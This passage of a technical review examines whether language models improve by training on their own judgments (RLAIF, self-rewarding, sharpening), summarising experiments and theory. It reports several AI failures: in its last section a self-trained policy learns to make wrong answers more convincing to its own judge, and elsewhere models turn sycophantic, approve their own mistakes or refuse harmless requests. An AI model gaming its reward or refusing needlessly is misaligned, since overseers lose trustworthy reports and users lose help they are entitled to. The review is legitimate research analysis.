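*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 21 tasks. The models judged answers written by three weaker ones. When whole datasets were compared, the better a model answered, the better it judged. Within a dataset, its judgments also looked far better on questions it had answered correctly. But the judges approved too many answers. On average, the share they approved was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. On questions the judge gets right, the answers it has to judge are usually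 right too, so a model could score well there by approving everything.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly, holding constant whether the judged answer was right. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, this correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 for all 11 models, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to between 0.41 and 0.59 when the judge received its own answer as a reference, which pushes it to solve the question and compare answers. The reference made judging more accurate only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly, since the other models' references were usually wrong.

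The low correlations suggest that judging is at least partly a different skill from answering. They would also be low if much of the judging were noise, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test models on their own answers, and Lu and colleagues found that stronger models are more likely to approve their own mistakes.

### Reasoning models

Most of the models discussed so far, apart from GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, predate the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that such training has changed the balance between judging and generating. In its benchmark, models must write what someone in an English-speaking setting between 1831 and 1930 might have written, such as an Indian historian's view of Macaulay's part in India's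 education. The correct answers come from texts of the period.

Underwood and colleagues took the answers on which a model had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and showed each one to the same model beside a genuine answer. Every reasoning model preferred the genuine text, at rates from 71 to 84 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The strongest models could often explain what was wrong, for example by pointing out signs of pastiche. The researchers contrast this with the paradox of 2023 and suggest that imitating the past may be an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to do, or that reasoning may have improved models' judgment relative to their writing.

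This is good evidence that a 2026 model can recognise its own bad answer when comparing it with a good one. In self-training, however, the labeler has only the policy's own attempts to rank, and all of them may be pastiche. A model might also tell a real Victorian text from a machine's imitation by style alone, without knowing which answer is sounder. Finally, the test used only answers that a Claude model had already scored badly, so it does not measure how often a model would reject its own good answers.

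Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 and saw no meaningful change in how well the models stated facts or in how well they checked them overall, though the OpenAI models became more likely to accept both true and false claims. The lack of change fits the explanation for Natural Questions, since more reasoning does not supply a fact that a model never learned.

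In mathematics, reasoning may both improve judgment and shrink the gap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. On six benchmarks, the models trained as judges solved about as many problems as the others, with much shorter reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the models having become better at noticing when a solution in progress was probably wrong. A model that does this while it writes discards some of the answers that a labeler would reject, so filtering its finished answers helps less.

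## Why a model might know more when judging than when writing

On some tasks, a model judges answers better than it writes them, although it uses the same weights for both. This may be because finding a good answer takes a long search while checking one doesn't. Another possibility is that the model has learned a great deal about human values that it rarely uses when it writes. Either explanation must be consistent with a theorem that seems to rule out self-improvement altogether.

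### The data-processing objection

By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let X be the world, Y the weights of a model, and Z the policy after training on that model's own labels. The new policy can't contain more information about the world than the old weights did.

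This is true, but the inequality limits information, and developers want better answers. In the wifi example, training raised the share of good answers from 30 to 63 per cent without teaching the policy anything about wifi or neighbours. Similarly, a student who starts checking her sums before handing them in will get more right without learning new arithmetic.

In addition, the inequality limits only what the best possible procedure could extract from the data, and real training extracts less. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO on people's comparisons of summaries. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the DPO-trained policy write 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO again on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred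 the new policy's summaries more often, although the second round used no new human judgments. The first round had evidently not used all the information in the comparisons.

Finally, the feedback depends on the designers' instructions as well as the model's weights. Suppose the designers had written "more harmful" instead of "less harmful", and the labeler's probability for the good wifi answer had dropped from 0.8 to 0.2. With τ = 1, the odds of the good answer would have fallen from 3:7 to 3:28, and the policy would write it about 10 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. The choice between those two words carries one bit of information and adds no facts about the world, but it determines which of the model's stored tendencies governs what it writes.

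So the theorem allows for self-improvement but gives no reason to expect it, because selection can just as easily bring out a model's worst tendencies.

### Searching and checking

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, argued early on that RLAIF works because evaluating a text is simpler for models than writing one. They had three Flan-T5 models write sentences combining given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then judge whether their own sentences met the requirement. People rated 27 per cent of the smallest model's sentences as correct, while 42 per cent of its judgments were right. The figures were 39 and 54 per cent for the middle model and 60 and 66 per cent for the largest.

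Most of this apparent advantage for judging disappears when the models are compared with a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 73 per cent of the smallest model's sentences were wrong, a judge that rejected them all would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Only the largest model did better than such a judge, by six points. Pang and colleagues call the test preliminary. In a more useful follow-up, they had a model answer again whenever it judged its first answer to be wrong, and accuracy rose on eight of 12 reasoning tasks. It rose from 50.7 to 57.2 per cent on one set of logic puzzles, but fell from 13.7 to 10.6 per cent on a task about keeping track of five shuffled objects.

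Neither test shows why judging would be easier. Swamy and colleagues propose a reason and then try to refute it. They want to explain why their experiments differed from their theory. In theory, if reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences, training a policy directly on comparisons should give the same result as training a reward model first and optimising against it. In their experiments, training a reward model first consistently worked better.

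One explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than a good policy, and networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. In a maze, for example, recognising a successful route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Once training has found a simple reward function, reinforcement learning needs to consider only the policies that do best under some simple reward function, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

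Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, which supports this explanation. The explanation also predicts that the advantage will vanish wherever checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. The first asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves very little to search through. The reward model raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points on ordinary summaries, but by at most about one point on two-word summaries.

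The second task measured quality by ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the new summary in the same order. A reward model can compute this score exactly only if it has memorised the reference, and a policy that had memorised the reference could write it out. The reward model gave no advantage on this task, even though the policy could still improve, as another pass of direct training helped slightly.

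This is good evidence that the difficulty of search matters. However, the reward models were trained on the preferences of people or of GPT-4o, so the experiments show that good judgment can be easier to learn than good writing, not that an ordinary model already judges its own work well. One side result comes closer to self-feedback. A DPO-trained policy implicitly scores each summary by how much more probable it makes that summary than its starting model did. Selecting among the policy's own summaries by this score improved its output, although a separate reward model ranked them better. But this policy had also been trained on human preferences.

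### Sharpening

In their paper on sharpening, Huang and colleagues turn the idea about search into a theory of self-training. They use "self-reward" to mean the score a model gives its own answers, and sharpening moves the model towards answers with high self-reward. Their proofs use the simplest score available, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may need training to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and with "No" 40 per cent. After "Yes", it divides its probability equally among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20 per cent. After "No", it continues in the same way 90 per cent of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36 per cent. Greedy decoding, which takes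 the most likely token at each step, begins with "Yes" and therefore misses the most likely answer.

Finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, like solving generalised sudoku, but calculating the probability of a finished answer only requires multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that this difference could be one source of a model's hidden knowledge. The weights already determine which answer is most likely, but finding it can take more computation than writing one answer allows. Training does that computation once, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every user.

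Their main negative result concerns coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to the best answer from the start. If y*(x) is the answer with the highest self-reward for prompt x, they define

C = E_x [1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)],

where π_base is the model before sharpening. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, C is 100. If it has a probability of one in a million, C is a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns by drawing answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of draws that grows at least roughly in proportion to C. Such a method can't reinforce an answer that never turns up. A simple procedure comes close to this limit. It draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the likeliest, and fine-tunes the model on those.

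One exception is a model in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of known features. A method that tries out unfamiliar answers can work out the weights from common answers, then use them to predict which rare answers would score well. The number of draws it needs depends on the number of features instead of C, though the proof also requires the best answer to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. Sharpening such a model multiplies all the weights by the same number, so its preferences become stronger but keep the same proportions.

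All these theorems are about reaching the answer with the highest self-reward. It is an assumption that this answer is also good, and Huang and colleagues tested it separately. They sampled 50 answers per question from each of seven models, on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This was more accurate than a single random draw for every model on every task, but it beat greedy decoding only some of the time. Sometimes drawing more answers made the results worse. Some models were so weak at a task that an answer's probability was a poor guide to whether it was right, and sometimes the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

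They also fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, became 19 per cent more accurate on the MATH competition problems than the original was with greedy decoding, but less than 2 per cent more accurate on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

This kind of sharpening would make the policy worse on the wifi request, because its most likely answer is the bad one, which it writes 70 per cent of the time. With a drift penalty of 1, sharpening on log-probability squares the odds and raises the share of bad answers from 70 to about 84 per cent. To improve the policy, the self-reward has to measure something other than how typical an answer is. Huang and colleagues note that a verdict from a judging prompt would also count as a self-reward, but they did not test one.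 Their theory would then describe how the policy comes to follow the verdict, but not why the verdict favours better answers than the policy usually writes.

### The latent value hypothesis

A polite refusal to help someone break into a neighbour's wifi takes very little search to find, so computational difficulty is a poor explanation for why a model would recommend a cracking app instead.

Young proposes a different explanation, the latent value hypothesis, for judgments about values. Pretraining text contains many discussions of what is harmful, such as debates about ethics and the rules of online forums, and the model learns from them. But it learned to write by predicting text of every kind, so its default writing makes little use of this knowledge. When the model is asked to judge harm directly, using a constitution, it draws on the knowledge to reach a verdict. Training on these verdicts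 then teaches it to use the knowledge when it writes.

The formal version represents each answer y to a prompt x by h(x, y), a list of numbers that stands for the network's internal state. It makes three assumptions, all of them linear:

- True safety: S(x, y) = ⟨h(x, y), v\*⟩ + ε
- Writing: log P_base(y | x) = ⟨h(x, y), w⟩ + g(x)
- Judging: P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(⟨h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂), v_c⟩)

The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. It is positive when the lists, seen as arrows, point in broadly the same direction. So v\* is the direction in which answers become safer, w is the direction the model favours when it writes, and v_c is the direction it favours when it judges under the constitution c. The term ε is the part of safety that the network doesn't encode, and g(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

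The third assumption is the standard rule for reward models, with r(x, y) = ⟨h(x, y), v_c⟩. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives

log π\*(y | x) = ⟨h(x, y), w + λv_c⟩ + g′(x), where λ = 1/τ.

Training thus changes the writing direction from w to w + λv_c. A lower price on drifting makes λ larger and moves the policy further towards the labeler's direction. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

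λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩,

where Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the representations among the answers that the policy already writes. If those answers vary equally in all directions, safety improves exactly when ⟨v_c, v\*⟩ is positive, which is the positive-correlation condition for the generation–verification gap in another form.

Young gives an example in two dimensions. Let v\* = (1, 0), so that only the first coordinate matters for safety. The model's writing direction, w = (0.1, 0.995), is nearly unrelated to v\*, while the constitution's direction, v_c = (0.95, 0.31), is close to it. With λ = 1, the new writing direction is w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305). The cosine between the writing direction and v\* (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) rises from 0.10 to 0.63.

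### Whether the judge has to know better

The example works because it gives the labeler a much better direction than the writer. Young tries to justify this with a proposition. If only a small fraction η of the pretraining text concerns values, then ⟨w, v\*⟩ should be about η. If the constitution activates a direction almost perfectly aligned with true values, then ⟨v_c, v\*⟩ is about 1, and the labeler's advantage is about 1 − η.

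The second premise assumes most of what the proposition is supposed to explain. The first rests on an intuition about dilution that could be wrong. Text about values may be rare overall and still strongly influence what a model writes when someone asks for help with a crime.

Young reports no new experiments and relies on earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues (2024), for example, found that a single direction governs refusal in each of 13 chat models. Erasing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The direction is also present in base models, before any safety training, which supports the idea that pretraining already encodes something relevant to safety. But a direction that controls refusal may not represent harm, and the finding doesn't show that a constitution activates this direction when the model judges.

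The hypothesis and the theorem also set different conditions. According to the abstract, RLAIF improves alignment when the constitution's direction correlates with true values better than the default writing direction does. The theorem requires only a positive correlation, so safety can improve even if the labeler's direction correlates with true values much less than the writer's does. As an example, let v\* = (1, 0) again, with a good writer, w = (0.8, 0.6), and a poor labeler, v_c = (0.3, 0.954). The table compares training on the labeler's verdicts at λ = 1 with doubling the strength of the writer's existing preferences.

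| Writing direction | Component along v\* | Cosine with v\* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: w = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| After RLAIF: w + v_c = (1.1, 1.554) | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| After sharpening: 2w = (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0.80 |

If the representations of all possible answers follow a standard normal distribution, the policy's average safety equals the component along v\*, so RLAIF raises it from 0.8 to 1.1. Yet safety now makes up a smaller share of the policy's preferences, because the labeler moved the policy much further in another direction than it did towards safety.

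The last row is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Both changes add a vector of length 1 to w, so both drift equally far from the starting model. Sharpening raises average safety to 1.6 without using a constitution or a separate judgment.

An increase in safety after RLAIF is therefore weak evidence that models know more about values when judging than when writing. A better test would compare RLAIF with an equal amount of sharpening that doesn't use the constitution. Researchers could also estimate the directions v_c and w from a model's internal states and check whether v_c is closer than w to a direction fitted to people's judgments of harm.

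### How much a network encodes

Even an ideal constitution can only draw on what the network encodes. Young measures this by ρ, the correlation between an answer's true safety and the part of it that the representation captures:

ρ² = ‖v\*‖² / (‖v\*‖² + σ_ε²),

where ‖v\*‖ is the length of v\* and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the part the network misses. Suppose someone has to pick the safer of two answers, and safety is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_S. A judge who sees true safety gains σ_S/√π on average over a random pick, where π is now the number 3.14. A judge who sees only the representation gains ρ times as much. For any constitution, the shortfall is then at least

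(1 − ρ)σ_S/√π.

If ρ = 0.8, the best possible constitution achieves 80 per cent of the available gain and falls short by about 0.11σ_S.

Young calls this the RLAIF ceiling. The formula gives the disadvantage compared with a judge who knows everything and chooses between the same two answers. It does not limit how safe a policy can become, because in the same linear model, increasing λ keeps raising average safety as long as the labeler's direction is good. The proof covers only the choice between two answers, though Young says standard arguments extend it to policies in general. If larger networks encode values better, they should also make better labelers, and Young takes the labeler-size results of Lee and colleagues as support for this.

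An appendix describes a separate limit: a network might encode harm perfectly, yet no wording of the constitution gets it to apply that knowledge in its verdicts. The theory doesn't explain how text activates a direction, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is or to predict which of two constitutions will work better.

### What the wording of a constitution could do

If a constitution can activate a good direction, another might activate a bad one. Replacing v_c with (−0.8, 0.6) in Young's first example changes the writing direction to (−0.7, 1.595) and lowers its cosine with v\* from 0.10 to −0.40, so the policy now favours unsafe answers. Young states as a theorem that constitutions with this effect exist whenever the pretraining text contains both antisocial and prosocial material. But the proof assumes that some prompt can reach a harmful direction, and the rest of the proof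 is the improvement condition with its sign reversed. The assumption is plausible, since pretraining text includes forums that endorse deception and violence.

Only someone with access to the training process could use such a constitution deliberately, and Young thinks accidental use is more likely. Principles that favour "authenticity" or tell a model not to be preachy might activate directions that point away from safety, although nobody reading them would object. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason for developers to test how a constitution changes a model's behaviour instead of only reading it.

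A constitution can also improve one value at the expense of another. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a direction, with an angle θ between them. The directions that improve both cover an angle of 180° − θ, so if θ is 60°, they cover 120° out of 360°, or a third of all directions. Young says that most constitutions improve both values when θ is below 90°. That can be true only if designers choose directions better than chance, because half of all directions make both values worse even when the two values agree perfectly.

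The linear theory fails for qualities that are best in moderation, such as formality, assertiveness or the amount of detail in an answer. Suppose the ideal level of detail is 5 on some scale and a policy's answers average 4. Training on a principle that favours more detail helps at first, but if it moves the average to 7, the policy ends up twice as far from the ideal as it started. For a policy that starts at 6, the same principle does harm immediately. Whatever the average, some answers already have enough detail or too much, and the principle makes those worse.

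Young accepts this as a limitation. Part of it comes from the assumption that a labeler always wants either more of something or less of it. A real labeler could be asked which answer has the right amount of detail, and might give its highest scores to answers in the middle. Another of Young's appendices allows for such curved scores, and training then helps if the scores correlate with quality among the policy's answers. But the explanation for why they would correlate no longer applies, because there is no single stored direction for the constitution to retrieve.

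### Agreement between judge and writer

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes RLAIF without assuming that the model has hidden knowledge of values. A model's behaviour can conflict with its statements about behaviour, including its verdicts on its own answers, and training can bring the two into line. RLAIF changes the behaviour to fit the verdicts, while other methods change the statements to fit the behaviour, for example by training a model to report accurately how often its answers are right.

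A disagreement between judge and writer can therefore be resolved by changing either one. If the labeler rejects the cracking app and the policy recommends it, the policy can learn to decline or the labeler can learn to approve of the app. Either change would make them consistent. In a single round of RLAIF, only the first can happen if the labeler stays fixed. Pang and colleagues kept the original model as the judge throughout training for stability. If the judge shares its weights with the policy and changes along with it, training for consistency doesn't favour the better outcome.

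Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency test uselessly, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that training for consistency can make models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary helpfulness training, or limiting how far training can change the model.

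Young's equations show that a policy can agree completely with a labeler that judges poorly. As λ grows, w + λv_c turns towards v_c, until the policy's preferences exactly match the labeler's. For the good writer and poor labeler in the table, this lowers the cosine between the writing direction and true safety from 0.80 towards 0.30.

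## Training with a labeler no stronger than the policy

The first experiments on whether a policy can improve under a labeler no stronger than itself date from 2022 to 2024. They used an early Anthropic assistant, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and some very small models, all now several generations old, so their numbers are not a guide to what current models can do. The experiments are still worth reading closely because in several of them people rated the trained policies, and because the designs differ in how much the labeler could have known that the policy didn't.

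### The same size but different training

In the main runs of Constitutional AI, a plain pretrained model labeled answers for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also had an assistant trained with RLHF on helpfulness alone, which often gave harmful answers to harmful requests. This assistant wrote the critiques and revisions that the policy learned from before reinforcement learning began. It labeled answers only in the variant where the labeler reasoned in writing first, because its written reasoning was usually better than the pretrained model's.

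Bai and colleagues tested whether such models could label by having them pick the better reply in 438 pairs. About half were new, harder pairs that mostly tested for subtle harms. Written reasoning made the larger models considerably more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

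Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation and judged the policy significantly less harmful after reinforcement learning than before it. Letting the labeler reason in writing made its labels much better, but it made the final policy only slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful.

The policy also beat one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the test instructions gave the winner an advantage. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer refusals that included an explanation over evasive ones. The human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that probably rewarded evasion.

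The policy improved on its own earlier average, which is the weakest of the three claims about exceeding a labeler's priors. It also beat what its labeler would write by default, but this is a low standard because the pretrained model was less helpful and more harmful than the policy was even at the start of reinforcement learning.

The experiment also cannot show that the policy gained values its labeler lacked, because the training drew partly on human judgments about helpfulness. After too much training, the policy gave overly harsh answers or told people who had sent hostile prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

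The same-size experiment of Lee and colleagues is easier to interpret, because only AI labels went into its reward model. In their standard set-up, the large version of PaLM 2 labeled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the smallest version (XS) was the policy. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of its starting point 71 per cent of the time. When PaLM 2 XS did the labeling too, the figure was 68 per cent. (Correcting for the length of the summaries lowers both figures to 59 per cent.)

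| Labeler | Agreement with human labels | Chose the same position in both orders | Accuracy of the resulting reward model | Trained policy preferred to its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 74.2% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | – | – |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 66.4% | 68% |

The difference between 71 and 68 per cent has a p-value of 0.07, so it may be due to chance. But a real gap of a few points would often produce a similar result, so the labeler's size may still matter.

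The 68 per cent figure supports only the weakest claim. The labeler may have passed on skills that the policy lacked, since only the labeler had general instruction training. Lee and colleagues also report no comparison between the policy's summaries and the labeler's own.

### How a weak labeler can still help

The small labeler agreed with people only 62.7 per cent of the time, 12.7 points better than guessing. Even that figure overstates its overall agreement, because Lee and colleagues measured only pairs where the human annotators were confident. Yet the policy trained on its labels did nearly as well as the one trained on the large model's labels.

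Part of the explanation is the kind of mistake that the small labeler made. In 56 per cent of pairs, it chose the same position after the experimenters swapped the two summaries, and in 99 per cent of those cases it chose whichever summary came second. Averaging the two orders largely cancels this habit. Suppose the averaged labels for those pairs were no better than coin flips. To reach 62.7 per cent overall, the labeler would have to be right on about 79 per cent of the remaining pairs, which is roughly as accurate as the large model was overall. (The averaged labels were probably a little better than coin flips, so the true figure is probably lower.)

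The reward model can also average out errors across different pairs. If 25 labelers each chose the better summary 62.7 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90 per cent of the time. No pair receives 25 labels in RLAIF, but the reward model learns from tens of thousands of pairs, many of them similar, so it tends to learn whatever pattern most of the labels share.

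The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The reward model trained on the small labeler's verdicts agreed with people 66.4 per cent of the time, more often than the labeler did. The large labeler agreed with people 78.0 per cent of the time, and the reward model trained on its verdicts did so 74.2 per cent of the time. These comparisons are rough, because Lee and colleagues tested labelers and reward models on different pairs.

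Errors in the same direction don't average out. If a labeler always prefers a confident tone, more labels only reinforce that preference in the reward model. A labeler that is right 62.7 per cent of the time is therefore much more useful if its errors are random than if they come from a consistent bias.

A labeler's accuracy is also only a rough guide to the quality of the resulting policy. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from the large model, using a different labeling prompt for each. The labels agreed with people 76.1 per cent of the time for the first policy and 78.0 per cent for the second, and raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59 per cent of the time. But the second policy's reward model was less accurate, at 74.2 per cent compared with 77.9 per cent for the first. Two policies are too few to show whether label accuracy or reward model accuracy matters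 more.

How the labeler's judgments are used to train the policy can matter as much as which model makes them. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeler, direct RLAIF, which uses no reward model, raised the preference for the trained policy's summaries from 68 to 74 per cent. Switching from the smallest labeler to the largest had raised it by only three points. When raters compared summaries from the two policies trained with the PaLM 2 XS labeler, they preferred those from direct RLAIF 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model, besides becoming outdated, fails to capture some of the labeler's judgment.

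### One checkpoint in both roles

For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues started the policy from an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS and used exactly the same checkpoint as the labeler. The labeler's prompt described it as an expert rater of helpful and honest answers and asked for a mark from 1 to 10. The experimenters then computed

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10,

where P(i | y, x) is the labeler's probability for the mark i. A labeler torn equally between 6 and 8 gives a score of 7. They rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

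Human raters preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 66 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues call this strict self-improvement, because no model with different training supplied the labels. The result supports two of the three claims. The policy beat its earlier average, and it beat what the labeler would write by default, since the labeler and the starting policy were the same model.

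The result doesn't settle the harder version of the second claim, in which the original model would also get several attempts and the labeler's request for helpfulness and honesty. It also doesn't show that the policy gained any knowledge.

"Strict" also needs a small qualification, because Lee and colleagues chose each policy's final version from four high-scoring checkpoints, using an off-the-shelf model's comparisons and their own reading of a dozen examples. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so it can't have taught the policy much, but it may have kept a bad checkpoint out of the results. They also give no length-corrected figure for this experiment. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, they found no meaningful gain from either human or AI feedback after correcting for length.

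Reasoning questions with known answers allow a test that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Pang and colleagues trained a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters on 12 sets of hard reasoning questions, without showing it the answers. The model wrote an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model said whether it was correct. A "yes" earned the policy a reward of 1 and a "no" earned 0. They call the method reinforcement learning contemplation. Averaging their results over the 12 tasks gives the following accuracies:

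| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 31.2% |
| Original model, choosing among several of its answers by its own judgment | 28.4% |
| Original model, majority vote over 40 answers | 35.5% |
| Policy trained on the original model's verdicts, one answer | 37.1% |
| Policy trained on the correct answers, one answer | 43.9% |

Training on the model's own verdicts produced just under half of the gain from training on the correct answers. It also passed a fairly demanding version of the second claim, because the policy's single answer was more accurate on average than the original model's vote over 40. (The vote was still more accurate on five of the 12 tasks.)

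In the second row, using the model's judgments to choose among several answers did worse than taking the original model's single answer. This is puzzling, because judgments good enough to train on should also be good enough to choose an answer. The sampling method may be partly responsible. The single answer was the model's deterministic output, whereas choosing among several answers requires drawing them at random, and random draws are often worse.

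Some of the improvement may also have come from the policy learning to give answers that the scoring program could recognise, rather than from better reasoning. Four tasks account for two-thirds of the total gain, and two of those ask yes-or-no questions. On these two, accuracy rose from 43.6 to 52.9 per cent and from 46.4 to 57.1 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent if yes and no were equally common. Results from a version with only 80 million parameters make this explanation more plausible. Its accuracy on a task with three options rose from 2.4 to 8 per cent, where guessing would score 33 per cent. A labeler that rejects incomplete or garbled answers can produce gains like these even if it can't tell good reasoning from bad.

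The policy improved only slightly on tasks outside its training, though better general reasoning should have improved its performance there too. After training on five tasks together, its average accuracy on five others rose by 0.8 points. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, reports a gain of 1.6 points on five other tasks after training on eight. More than half of that gain came from one dataset about recognising emotions.

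The extended study also includes newer but still small models. A three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model improved by 15 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and a Qwen-2.5 coding model of the same size improved by 14 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The programming result is useful because a persuasive explanation can't make a faulty program pass its tests. None of these results shows that the policy learned new facts, and the method gave it no source of them.

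The labeler in these experiments stayed fixed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead has the policy label its own answers, then uses the updated policy as the labeler for the next round. The first round is still same-checkpoint RLAIF, because the same model writes the answers, labels them and is then trained on the results.

That model learned to judge partly from human data. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judgments, but they kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. The fine-tuned model agreed with people on 78.7 per cent of answer pairs, compared with 65.1 per cent for a version trained without the judging examples. The wording of the judging prompt mattered more, since the version without those examples agreed with people on only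 26.6 per cent of pairs when the prompt used a different five-point scale.

For the first round, another model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer out of five, with one point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and completeness. It scored every answer three times, and the experimenters averaged the scores. They then used DPO to train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, 3,964 pairs in all.

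GPT-4 compared the policy's answers before and after this round. The new answers won 55.5 per cent of the comparisons and lost 11.7 per cent, and the rest were ties. The new answers were also about 40 per cent longer, which may have influenced GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues also rated answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and reached similar conclusions. They used another outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training.

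The policy therefore beat its own earlier average and its labeler's default answers. The human evidence is weaker than in Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, because here the researchers were the raters. The policy's agreement with people when judging also rose slightly, from 78.7 to 80.4 per cent, although the round added no new examples of judging.

Yuan and colleagues found little sign that the model gained new knowledge. The method helped with most kinds of request but not with mathematics or logical reasoning, and they conclude that it mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. On the trivia set Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 35.5 to 33.1 per cent after the first round. They also report that adding only highly rated answers to the training data did not help, whereas training on pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers did. Useful judgments can thus fail to improve a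 policy if the update ignores the lower-rated answers.

### More recent tests

By 2026, same-checkpoint labeling was common enough to serve as a baseline for other methods. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) compares its method with training in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B labels each of the policy's answers correct or incorrect.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) supports the finding that a larger labeler may add little. It describes a way to turn a judge's verdict on a whole answer into more detailed rewards. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with itself as the judge, did almost as well on four benchmarks, mostly in science and medicine, as the same model trained with much larger judges, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. But this compares labelers with each other, so it's weak evidence about whether the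 policy surpassed any of them.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model on GSM8K, using the model's own verdicts as rewards. In the first of five runs, one round of training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 65 to 81 per cent, while the share of correct answers went from 24.2 to 23.4 per cent. Acceptance rose in three of the five runs, but accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point in any run.

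The judge accepted at least 54 per cent of wrong answers from the start. Its overall acceptance rate was 65 per cent, and correct answers could account for only part of that, even if it accepted all of them. Reinforcement learning could then raise the reward by making wrong answers more convincing, which is easier than solving more problems.

A different model also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after the training. In the first run, a Qwen3 judge with four billion parameters accepted 34.5 per cent of them before the round and 61.7 per cent afterwards. This is a reason for caution about any self-training result judged only by another model, including the GPT-4 comparisons of Yuan and colleagues.

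The researchers also tried rewards from a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Its acceptance rate stayed very close to the policy's true accuracy, but that accuracy still did not reliably improve. One round may have been too short, and the policy's starting accuracy is suspiciously low. Song and colleagues measured 48.8 per cent on the same benchmark for a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the Gemma model was probably answering under some restriction. The experiment shows that the scores a model gives itself can rise without its answers becoming more accurate, but it does not show how often this happens when a model can reason freely.

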